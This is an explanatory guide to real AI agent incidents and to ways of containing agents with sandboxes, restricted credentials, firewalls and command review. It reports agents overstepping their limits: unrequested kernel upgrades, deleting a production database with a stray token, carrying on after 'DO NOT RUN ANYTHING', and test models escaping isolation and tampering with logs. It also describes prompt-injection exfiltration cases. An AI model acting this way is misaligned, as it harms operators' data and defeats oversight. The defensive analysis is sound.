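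Shlegeris had written the agent in a few hundred lines of Python that let Anthropic's Claude run shell commands on his laptop. He didn't know the address of the computer on his network that accepted SSH connections, so he asked whether the agent could connect to it over SSH with the username "buck". He then walked away and forgot that the agent was running. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* includes his post about the incident.

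The post and Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which quotes The Register's report, give this sequence:

1. The agent tried to connect and failed, because it had no address for the desktop.
2. It scanned the network with Nmap, which didn't identify any machine running SSH, and then tried simpler tools until it found the desktop.
3. It logged in without a password, because Shlegeris had set up SSH keys (files that prove a user's identity).
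4. It read the desktop's system information and started upgrading software, including the kernel, the core of the operating system.
5. The upgrade was slow, so the agent investigated why.
6. The upgrade finished, but the agent found that the desktop didn't have the new kernel. It edited the settings of GRUB, the program that loads the kernel at startup.
7. It restarted the desktop, which failed to start.

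The agent had done what Shlegeris asked once it logged in. He told The Register that he had expected it to find the computer, "then stop". He came back after ten minutes, saw what it had been doing, and was "amused enough to just let it continue". According to his post, he decided this after the agent edited GRUB, so he could probably have stopped it before the restart and restored the old settings while the desktop was still running.

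The later steps were possible because the account "buck" could use sudo, a program that runs commands with root privileges. Without that right, the agent could still have logged in, but it couldn't have replaced the kernel or edited the startup settings. Slashdot's headline about the agent promoting itself is misleading, because the agent used rights the account already had.

A Slashdot commenter quoted the agent's standing instructions, under which it didn't need to ask before installing software and should "just continue" whenever it could do so without help. The commenter also pointed out that the desktop's login message showed 227 available updates. The instructions make the upgrade much less surprising, but Shlegeris still hadn't asked for it. Another commenter guessed that the original request had dropped out of the model's limited context, but nobody has confirmed this.

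The edit to GRUB may have been unnecessary. A Linux machine normally keeps running its old kernel until somebody restarts it, so the agent may have mistaken normal behavior for a fault.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

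The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate set-up for tests, it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It used an API token, which works like a password for programs, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the production volume and the backups that Railway stored with it. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old.

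Abdelwahab, giving the hosting company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway later recovered the database with all its data and that it keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disasters. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so its statement that three months of reservations were gone is out of date.

The two accounts also differ on tokens. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power, while Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project and says that this one had the widest scope available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane's complaint is still partly valid, because the narrower tokens are restricted only by workspace or project, not by action. A token for managing the production project's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that project's database.

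Nobody has established why the agent chose to delete a volume. When Crane asked it afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, may be wrong, because models often misdescribe their own actions. The agent also cited a rule against destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Deleting a volume through Railway isn't a git command, so the rule as quoted didn't clearly cover it.

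Secondary reports of both cases contain errors. Neowin's summary says that Shlegeris had asked for software updates, which contradicts the post in the same article. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to the production environment, but by Crane's account, the agent got in with a token it had found.

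### A television season that an agent probably didn't delete

Unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that a production company gave an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent deleted the whole season, as reported in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 14 October 2026). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

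The same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the AI claim as disputed. Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026) reported both versions, giving human error and a failed backup under the headline but a deletion by AI in the text.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup for the loss and said the raw footage still existed. Editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

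TV4's finding is better evidence than the claims of Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, though TV4 was investigating its own show and the sources may know something it doesn't. For now, the case belongs under human error, but a working backup would have saved the season no matter who or what deleted it.

### Sorting the causes

Leaving the television season aside, the two agent cases have different causes, and PocketOS's had several at once.

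| Cause | Shlegeris's desktop | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong command | Probably, since the machine failed to start after the agent changed its startup settings | No, the request did what it was written to do |
| Wrong belief about the target | Possibly, if the agent took a normal state for a failed upgrade | Probably, if its explanation is right and it expected to affect only staging |
| Overreach | Yes, it upgraded a machine it was only supposed to log in to | Yes, nobody had asked it to delete anything |
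| Credentials found along the way | No, Shlegeris had set up the key and the rights | Yes, it took a token from an unrelated file |
| Backups within reach | Unknown | Yes, the same request deleted them |

Each cause needs a different remedy. Testing on a copy will usually expose a wrong command, but not a wrong belief about the target, because a command to delete a volume can run correctly in the test even if the agent has mistaken a production volume for a staging one. To catch that mistake, the agent has to look up the target's name, its environment and the services that use it immediately before the change. Clear labels help, since neither an agent nor a person can tell much about a volume from a long string of letters and digits.

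Agents can be more likely to take a restricted action when they lack information about whether it is allowed than when it is clearly prohibited. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave six models 27 office tasks in which company records determined whether an action was allowed. The agents took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records ruled it out, and in 10.3% when the deciding records were missing. Four privacy tasks produced most of the difference. In the other 23, the rates were 2.9% and 4.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The tasks were also office work, so the result only suggests that an agent might treat an unlabelled server as one it is allowed to change.

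Operators can limit overreach by stating where a task ends, for example with the instruction "log in, report the address and stop". To reduce the risk from credentials an agent finds, they can remove old tokens from files and use restricted accounts. Restricted accounts limit what an agent can do with the credentials it has.

### Signs of trouble before the damage

Both incidents had a warning sign before the damage. Shlegeris's agent kept running commands after it had finished its task. PocketOS's agent responded to a mismatched credential by searching unrelated files for a token, which a routine fix in staging shouldn't require.

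A plan to delete and recreate something is another warning sign, because it destroys the old version before anyone knows that the new one works. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, cite a press report that an Amazon agent looking for a fault chose to "delete and recreate" part of a live system and caused an outage of about 13 hours.

The most serious sign is an agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. In that situation, the user should end the agent's program rather than repeat the instruction, and revoke any token it has used.

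These signs help only if somebody sees them in time. Shlegeris was away for ten minutes. Halamish and Tokarev also describe a Windows user who complained that Claude Code deleted much of their main drive while it was left alone for about 40 minutes. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so the last realistic chance to step in was during the search for a token.

### Why 188 cases don't give a rate

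Halamish and Tokarev, of the security company Cyera, made the largest public attempt to count such damage. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

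Nobody can calculate how often agents cause this damage, because nobody knows how many similar tasks they have carried out, including those where nothing went wrong. The collection includes 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code. If agents had carried out a million comparable tasks in the period, that would be about one case per 15,400 tasks, and with a billion tasks it would be one per 15.4 million. Both figures assume that every case became public, and Halamish and Tokarev believe that most don't.

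The researchers found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. This trend also doesn't show whether agents became riskier per task. If use grew faster than the number of cases, agents became safer per task.

The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, 218 in total, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. The cases also vary in quality. The collection includes incidents with robotaxis that stopped in traffic as well as incidents with servers. It lists PocketOS as having permanently lost some data, although Railway had announced a full recovery about a month earlier. One source is the OECD's incident tracker, where the summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*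 (2026) is marked as AI-generated. Cyera also sells a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

The collection still shows that agents have deleted databases, run up bills and invented records. An administrator can use it as a list of things to guard against, but not to estimate how likely any of them is.

### Upgrading a kernel so that it can fail safely

Suppose an administrator wants an agent to upgrade the kernel on a server that runs an online shop and stores its orders. Shlegeris's agent attempted roughly this. If the upgrade stops the server from starting, the server can't run the commands needed to repair it.

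The agent should begin by writing a plan, using only read-only commands. For a kernel upgrade, it notes the current kernel version, the free space where the server stores its kernels, and any drivers that need rebuilding for the new kernel. Ubuntu's package manager can simulate an upgrade and list the changes it would make. The administrator then reads the plan, which should name the server, the exact change, the test for success and how to undo the change. If the request was for a new kernel and the plan lists 227 packages, the administrator can catch the problem before the agent changes anything.

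Railway has a similar feature called staged changes, which collects edits to a project for review before they take effect. The PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's protections by sending its request through an older route that didn't have them. A review step protects a server only if the agent has no other way to make the change.

The next step is to try the upgrade on a copy. The administrator can restore last night's backup onto a separate virtual machine, which also tests the backup. The copy must have its own passwords and tokens and no connection to the live database, because otherwise a mistake in the test can damage live systems. The agent then installs the new kernel on the copy and restarts it. A virtual machine may have different disk and network hardware from the real server, so a missing driver might not show up until the real upgrade.

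Just before the real upgrade, the administrator takes a snapshot, a record of everything on a disk at one moment. This usually takes seconds, because the storage system only has to save what changes afterwards. The database should briefly pause writing, or the snapshot will capture the disk as a power cut would leave it. Most databases can recover from that state, but it is worth testing the recovery on the copy.

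Restoring a snapshot also removes everything written since it was taken. If the administrator takes one at 2 a.m. and finds a fault at 9 a.m., restoring the whole server loses seven hours of customer orders. If the orders are on a separate disk, the administrator can restore only the system disk and leave the orders as they are.

The agent should then update only the kernel and leave the other updates for later. If it installed all 227 updates at once and one of them stopped the server from starting, finding the faulty update by testing half of the remaining candidates each time could take eight rounds, each requiring a restart.

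Ubuntu normally keeps the previous kernel installed, and GRUB can start either one. An administrator can also set GRUB to try the new kernel once and return to the old one at the next restart. If the new kernel fails, the administrator can power-cycle the server from the hosting provider's control panel, and it will start with the old kernel. This setting doesn't work with every disk setup, so the administrator should test it on the copy too.

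After the restart, a person or a separate program checks that the server is running the new kernel, that an administrator can log in from another machine, and that a customer can place an order. The administrator makes the new kernel the default only after these checks pass. The old kernel and the snapshot can stay for a few days, in case a fault appears only under heavy traffic.

If a check fails, the agent should go back to the old kernel and report the failure rather than try to repair the new one. The rollback has already been tested, whereas a repair would be another untested change. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. In Shlegeris's case, the desktop was running until the agent tried to fix the boot settings.

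### Backups that the agent can't delete

A snapshot usually sits in the same storage system as the original, so it doesn't replace a backup. If that system fails or somebody deletes the volume, both can be lost. A backup is also at risk if the agent has, or could find on the server, an account or token that can delete it.

To protect backups from an agent, an administrator can have a separate machine log in to the server and copy the data, without storing any password or key on the server that gives access to the backup machine. An agent with root privileges could still destroy everything on the server, but it couldn't reach the copies. Another option is storage that prevents anyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a file before a set date. Either way, the administrator should keep several older versions, because the next backup will include any damage that nobody has noticed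 yet.

How often to make backups depends on how much work the organisation can tolerate losing. A nightly backup limits the loss to about a day's work at most, provided the backups work. TV4's backups did not work, and the only way to discover such a problem beforehand is to restore a backup now and then.

Delayed deletion is a simpler form of protection. Railway's website already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, and its API has done the same since the PocketOS case. In sungkhum's discussion of the case, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway customer reported adding a separate backup anyway. That was sensible, because a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is gone by Sunday afternoon, before many small companies would check.

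### What nobody can undo

Backups restore data on a server, but they can't reverse effects outside it, such as an email the agent has sent. If an agent sends customer records to an outside service, or prints a password where strangers can read it, restoring a disk doesn't make the information secret again. The administrator can replace the password but not the customers' addresses. Deleting the only copy of an encryption key is almost as bad as deleting the data, because nobody can read the files that remain.

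Money is often hard to recover too. Halamish and Tokarev list a program that ran up a $47,000 bill by making 2.3 million paid requests in a weekend, and a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours retrying the same task. A spending limit has to be in place before the agent starts. A person should approve each of the other actions in advance, because there is no rollback to test.

Restoring data doesn't undo the disruption caused while it was missing, either. On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, but too late to help that morning's customers.

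## Limiting what generated code can reach

If an agent sends a password to an outsider, restoring a backup can't undo the leak. To prevent it, an administrator has to store the password where the agent's code can't read it, or block the code from connecting to the outsider. The operating system, a firewall or a service provider can enforce these limits regardless of what the model outputs.

Instructions to the model are much weaker than limits on what its code can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. Blocking the outside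 address or putting the credentials out of reach would have stopped every attempt.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and proposes a design for the surrounding systems that limits the damage. The paper covers agents that manage cloud systems and does not measure how well the design works. Making the same assumption is still a good way to test any set-up, because a limit that stops an attacker usually stops an honest mistake too.

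### What each limit stops

Under the principle of least privilege, a program or account gets only the rights that its task needs. Several kinds of limit put this into practice for an agent:

| Limit | What enforces it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted account | The operating system | Changes to files and settings outside the account's rights | Reading files that every account may read |
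| Short-lived credentials for one task | The service that checks them | Use of an old token, or of one meant for another job | Misuse within the task's own rights |
| Read-only access | The operating system, database or cloud service | Edits and deletions during diagnosis | Leaks of whatever the agent reads |
| File isolation | The operating system or a virtual machine | Access to files outside chosen folders | Damage inside those folders |
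| Egress control | A firewall or proxy outside the agent | Traffic to other people's machines and unapproved addresses | Misuse of approved addresses |
| Spending and rate caps | The provider for money, a firewall or gateway for traffic and actions | Runaway bills, floods of probes, endless repairs | Harm from a single cheap action |
| Logs the agent can't alter | A separate machine with its own accounts | Erased or rewritten records | The damage that the logs record |

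A restricted account takes almost no effort to set up, but its permissions can be too coarse. On Kubernetes, for example, an account that can change how many copies of a program are running can also set the number to zero, which switches the program off. Podala Narasimha adds a rule that rejects requests from an agent's account to set the number to zero or delete a program. Kubernetes checks the rule, so it still applies if somebody steals the agent's token and bypasses the agent's usual tools.

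PocketOS's agent could delete a database because a token that Crane had created for managing domain names also allowed deletions. A token limited to domain names, or one that had expired when Crane finished that work, would have prevented the deletion. It's better still to keep credentials away from the agent altogether. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends a proxy, a program outside the agent's enclosure that receives its requests, adds the credential and passes them on. The agent can't leak a credential it never sees, but it can still misuse it, because the proxy will add the credential to a request to delete a volume unless somebody has set the proxy to refuse such requests.

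Nagashima (2026), in *Coding Agents in KVM*, points out that deleting a compromised virtual machine doesn't cancel the tokens that somebody has copied from it. The administrator has to revoke those separately.

Read-only access suits diagnosis, but it doesn't protect secrets. Configuration folders often contain passwords and keys, so the administrator has to exclude the files that hold them or give the agent copies of only the files it needs. Podala Narasimha's read-only role for Kubernetes excludes access to stored secrets and the right to run commands inside a container.

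Nagashima's KVM-Agent gives an agent root access inside its own virtual machine. A firewall in that machine blocks local addresses by default, but an agent with root access can switch it off. To limit outbound traffic reliably, a rule has to be on the host (the computer that runs the virtual machine) or on a separate device.

Data can leak even through an approved address. Anthropic describes a case in which instructions hidden in a file led its Claude Cowork product to send a user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. The egress filter allowed the traffic because Cowork needs that service to work. Anthropic now advises treating approval of an address as permission to use everything the service there offers.

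A budget alert doesn't stop an agent from spending, so the provider has to refuse further requests once spending reaches a limit, and the agent's credentials must not allow it to raise that limit. The coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours was spending $1,400 an hour. At that rate, it would have spent another $11,200 if its owner had read an email alert eight hours after it was sent. A cap would also have kept down the DN42 agent's Amazon bill.

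Agents also need a limit on how often they can repeat an action. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they can start without an attacker. If a website fails because its database is down, an agent may keep restarting the website. A program between the agent and the server can count the restarts, block any after the third and alert a person.

An agent with root can rewrite any log on the machine it runs on. That machine should therefore send each entry to another machine immediately, through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent could still add false entries, but the earlier ones would remain.

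### What an enclosure shares with its host

Nagashima and Anthropic both compare the main ways to enclose an agent. The types differ most in how much they share with the host:

| Type | Shared with the host | Separate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | The kernel, installed programs and any permitted files | A restricted view of files and network | Very low |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the administrator connects | Its own files, running programs and network settings | Low |
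| Container with gVisor | Limited use of the kernel | A substitute for most kernel functions | Simple requests to the kernel take about twice as long, and some file-heavy work 10 to 200 times as long |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and the software that simulates a computer | Its own kernel and operating system | Memory, start-up time and another system to update |
| Dedicated machine | Nothing, apart from the network it is on | Everything | A whole computer |

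The kernel controls everything else on the computer, so code in an ordinary container may take over the host if it exploits a flaw in the shared kernel. With gVisor, the code first has to get past a substitute kernel that handles most of the container's requests. In a virtual machine, it has to get past the software that simulates the computer.

Anthropic notes that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the software that runs it and on the devices that software simulates. Virtual machines aren't necessarily slow, since Firecracker, which leaves out most simulated devices, can start one in under 125 milliseconds.

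Users can undo the benefits of stronger isolation when they share parts of the host for convenience. For example, sharing the host's home folder with a virtual machine exposes the files the virtual machine was supposed to protect. Nagashima keeps a shared clipboard so that users can copy login links out of the virtual machine, and accepts that the agent may see whatever else they have copied on the host.

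### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code has a process-level sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, by default these commands can write only to the current working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. They can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list of approved addresses. The list starts empty.

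Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why file limits and network limits depend on each other. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could read the user's SSH keys and send them out. If only the network were limited, the agent could still gain network access by changing files that programs outside the sandbox rely on.

Anthropic reported that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure doesn't measure whether the commands that ran without a prompt did more or less damage than before.

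The defaults also let commands read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials. An agent could therefore still have found PocketOS's token in an unrelated file, although the network limits could have blocked the deletion if nobody had approved Railway's address. An administrator can list credentials to hide. For some of them, the sandbox can show commands a placeholder while the proxy inserts the real value in requests to approved addresses.

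Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it doesn't cover the tools that Claude uses to read and edit files directly. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, though in most modes a person or a second model must approve first. Settings can block both behaviors, and an administrator who relies on the sandbox should turn them on.

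Scanners don't work in this sandbox, and neither does ping. Nmap opens its own connections instead of going through the proxy, and Anthropic warns that such programs fail even when their destination is on the approved list. An agent that misread the failure could report that no machines had answered. The administrator can exempt the scanner from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access to files and the network. Firm limits on a scan that needs network access therefore have to be enforced outside this sandbox.

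### A configuration for scanning one range

The sample permission for the office allowed connections to four ports across 10.1.1.0/24, except on the door-lock controller at 10.1.1.20. An administrator could enforce most of it as follows:

1. A spare computer with a fresh operating system does the scanning and nothing else. The agent can have root there, because the computer holds nothing worth stealing.
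2. The agent's loop runs on a different computer, which sends commands to the scanning machine. VentureBeat describes a similar split in one of Anthropic's products, where the loop runs on Anthropic's systems and the commands run on the customer's. The scanning machine then needs no route to the model's provider.
3. The scanning machine stores no passwords, tokens or private keys. The key for logging in to it stays on the computer that controls it.
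4. A separate firewall lets the scanning machine open connections only to the four ports on the permitted addresses. It blocks everything else, over both IPv4 and IPv6. On a firewall that applies the first matching rule, the block on 10.1.1.20 has to come before the rule that allows the range.
5. The firewall passes at most 50 probes a second, and the rule that allows the scan expires after ten minutes.

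Any script the model writes can reach only 1,020 combinations of address and port and send at most 30,000 probes (50 × 600), far too few for Nmap's default scan of the range.

The scanning machine must be on a separate network so that its traffic passes through the firewall. If it had an address on the office network, such as 10.1.1.30, its traffic to other machines there would go straight through the local switch and bypass the firewall. From a separate network, however, the remote login port will look filtered on any desktop that accepts logins only from its own network. If that matters, the administrator can scan from a virtual machine on the office network and have its host filter the traffic.

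The rate cap can also spoil the results. If the scanner sends 60 probes a second, the firewall drops ten of them, and open ports may wrongly appear filtered. The scanner should therefore run at about 40 a second, with the firewall's limit in place in case it exceeds that rate. At 40 a second, the scan would take about 26 seconds, or 77 if every probe needed three tries. If the firewall's counter shows that it dropped any permitted probes, the administrator should repeat the scan.

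These rules don't fully enforce the ban on login attempts, because an agent that is allowed to connect to port 22 can also try a password there. Some firewalls can cut off a connection after its first few packets, which lets the agent see that the port is open but not log in. Otherwise, the administrator can give the agent a fixed scanning tool instead of a shell.

Before the agent starts, a person should test the firewall from the scanning machine. A permitted address should respond, while the door-lock controller, an address outside the range and a public website should all be unreachable. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a November 2026 guide for Linux users, reports that one setting meant to cut off the network let everything through without warning when tested.

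### A configuration for reading a server's logs

Suppose an agent has to find out why the office's web server failed overnight. Some of the logs may be readable only by root, but the agent doesn't need root access or even an account on the server. A log forwarder, a small program that does the same thing every time, can read the logs and copy each new entry to a second machine, where the agent can read it.

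The forwarder should also remove passwords, tokens and customers' details before the entries leave the server. Podala Narasimha recommends redacting such data at the source, partly to keep it from an outside model provider. Some risk remains because a filter will miss secrets in formats it doesn't recognise.

On the second machine, the agent's commands run in a container with no network access and no credentials. They can read the log folder but write only to a scratch folder. The agent's loop, which exchanges text with the model, runs outside the container. Even if an attacker has planted an instruction in a log entry, the agent's commands can't change the server or contact the attacker. The instruction can still distort the agent's report, so the original logs need checking.

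A spending cap matters here because logs can be huge. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that averages very roughly four characters. A gigabyte of logs is about 250 million tokens, and sending it to a model once would cost $750 at an illustrative price of $3 per million. A $5 cap would cover about 7 megabytes, before counting the model's replies. The agent should use ordinary search tools to find the entries from the minutes before the failure, and send only those to the model.

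If the agent finds the cause, fixing it may require root on the live server. The administrator can make the fix or give the agent a temporary account that can do only one thing, such as restart the web server. On Linux, sudo can limit which commands an account can run as root. The administrator has to choose them carefully, because many programs can start other programs, and an agent that can run one of those as root may be able to run anything.

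### The OpenAI incident and the case for stronger isolation

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking cybersecurity tests escaped the environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the tests. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) counts four compromised services in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs, which is a good reason to keep logs out of an agent's reach.

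OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in response to the incident, the company is building more isolated sandboxes for code that models write. The company is also adding layers of network control so that one compromised service doesn't give access to the internet or to other internal networks.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to more of its training and tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. Staff had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the response was inadequate. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show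 within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Experts disagree about whether the incident shows that ordinary isolation is inadequate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, traces the escalation to one shared component that had more access than it needed, a familiar failure of least privilege. Similarly, in Anthropic's own products, the established software for virtual machines and containers worked, but a proxy that Anthropic had built itself failed. Anthropic's misconfigured security tests had also left models connected to the internet.

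There is also good evidence that capable models need stronger containment. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the models still found previously unknown flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester at the security company Trail of Bits who found that GPT-5.6-Cyber could defeat an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The tester warned that even a simulated display gives a model more to attack. This warning is relevant to KVM-Agent, which gives agents a full graphical desktop. An agent that only reads logs or scans ports doesn't need one.

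Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, helped investigate the incident. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months. Cotra wants developers to train models that aren't inclined to cheat on their tests. An administrator can't retrain a model, but can choose one with a better record.

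The claim that isolation works "if properly configured" is hard to disprove, because after any escape someone can point to a setting that should have been different. It also doesn't help an administrator who has to judge the settings beforehand. Whiteley (2026) argues in *The AI escape is a red herring* that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

How much isolation an agent needs depends on its task. The worst failures involved models with weakened safeguards that had been told to attack software. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and scaffold could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. A well-tested conventional set-up is therefore reasonable for an agent that lists open ports or reads logs. An agent that tests whether systems can be broken into needs stronger isolation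 and a person watching it. Experts who spoke to Alspach think the most capable models may need test environments with no outside connection, which works for practice targets but not for scanning a live office network.

Isolation can make monitoring harder. Anthropic found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork also hid the agent from the security software that companies run on employees' computers. An administrator can instead monitor the firewall outside the enclosure. In the office configuration, the scanning machine has no reason to contact anything outside the permitted range, so a single blocked attempt justifies stopping the scan and investigating.

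## Approving or blocking each command before it runs

Sandboxes and firewalls can't stop an agent from misusing access that its task requires. An agent that clears old logs from a server needs permission to delete files there, and it could delete the wrong ones. Reviewing each command just before it runs can catch some of these mistakes. The reviewer can be a person who approves or rejects the command, a program that applies fixed rules, or a second language model.

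Here, a miss is a dangerous command that the judge allows, and a false alarm is a harmless command that it blocks. A judge that blocked everything would never miss, so a low miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

### People who click "approve"

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Because nearly every request is harmless, people get used to clicking "approve" and keep doing it when a dangerous command appears.

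Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

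The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow a command, stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester approved. Requiring a tired tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

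The result needs independent confirmation because Anthropic ran the study on its own product, Claude Code, and published it while making the classifier the default. The testers had no servers or data of their own at risk, and an administrator about to change a company's only customer database would probably read the prompt more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The gap is too wide to dismiss, although the 13.6% figure may not hold for administrators.

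In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That doesn't prove they are careless, because if 5 commands in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. People's settings are better evidence of carelessness. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips prompts.

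Independent research supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than other developers for six of seven types of action. These answers are self-reported, but people are unlikely to exaggerate their carelessness.

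Even an attentive person may lack the information to decide whether to approve a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than other prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. One prompt named only a setup script, so approving it meant approving whatever the script contained.

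Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Relying on interruption can work when an agent goes wrong slowly, but not when it deletes a database within seconds, as happened at PocketOS.

### Fixed rules

Rules don't get tired, and they take almost no time to apply. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a program that checks shell commands with fixed rules and consults a language model only about borderline cases. Unlike a syntax check, it tries to work out whether a command is dangerous:

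1. **Normalise.** CARE rewrites the command in a standard form and removes simple disguises, without running it.
2. **Parse.** It separates the command into its parts, such as the program, the options and the files it will affect.
3. **Score.** It gives the command four scores from 0 to 1: for the kind of program (*k*), the files (*f*), any match with 139 known dangerous patterns (*p*), and suspicious structure (*s*). The total is 0.3*k* + 0.3*f* + 0.3*p* + 0.1*s*.
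4. **Decide.** It allows a command that scores below 0.15, denies one that scores 0.35 or more, and marks anything in between with a warning.

The first row of the table below applies the published scores to a harmless command, and the other two rows are Liu and colleagues' own examples.

| Command | Program | Files | Pattern | Structure | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the file that names the Linux version | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | Allow |
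| Delete everything in the log folder, in disguised form | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.975 | Deny |
| Copy a folder to another machine | 0.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.345 | Warn |

CARE immediately denies some commands in the warning range, such as those that write to a protected file. It sends the rest to a language model, with instructions to block when in doubt. The model allowed the copy in the third row.

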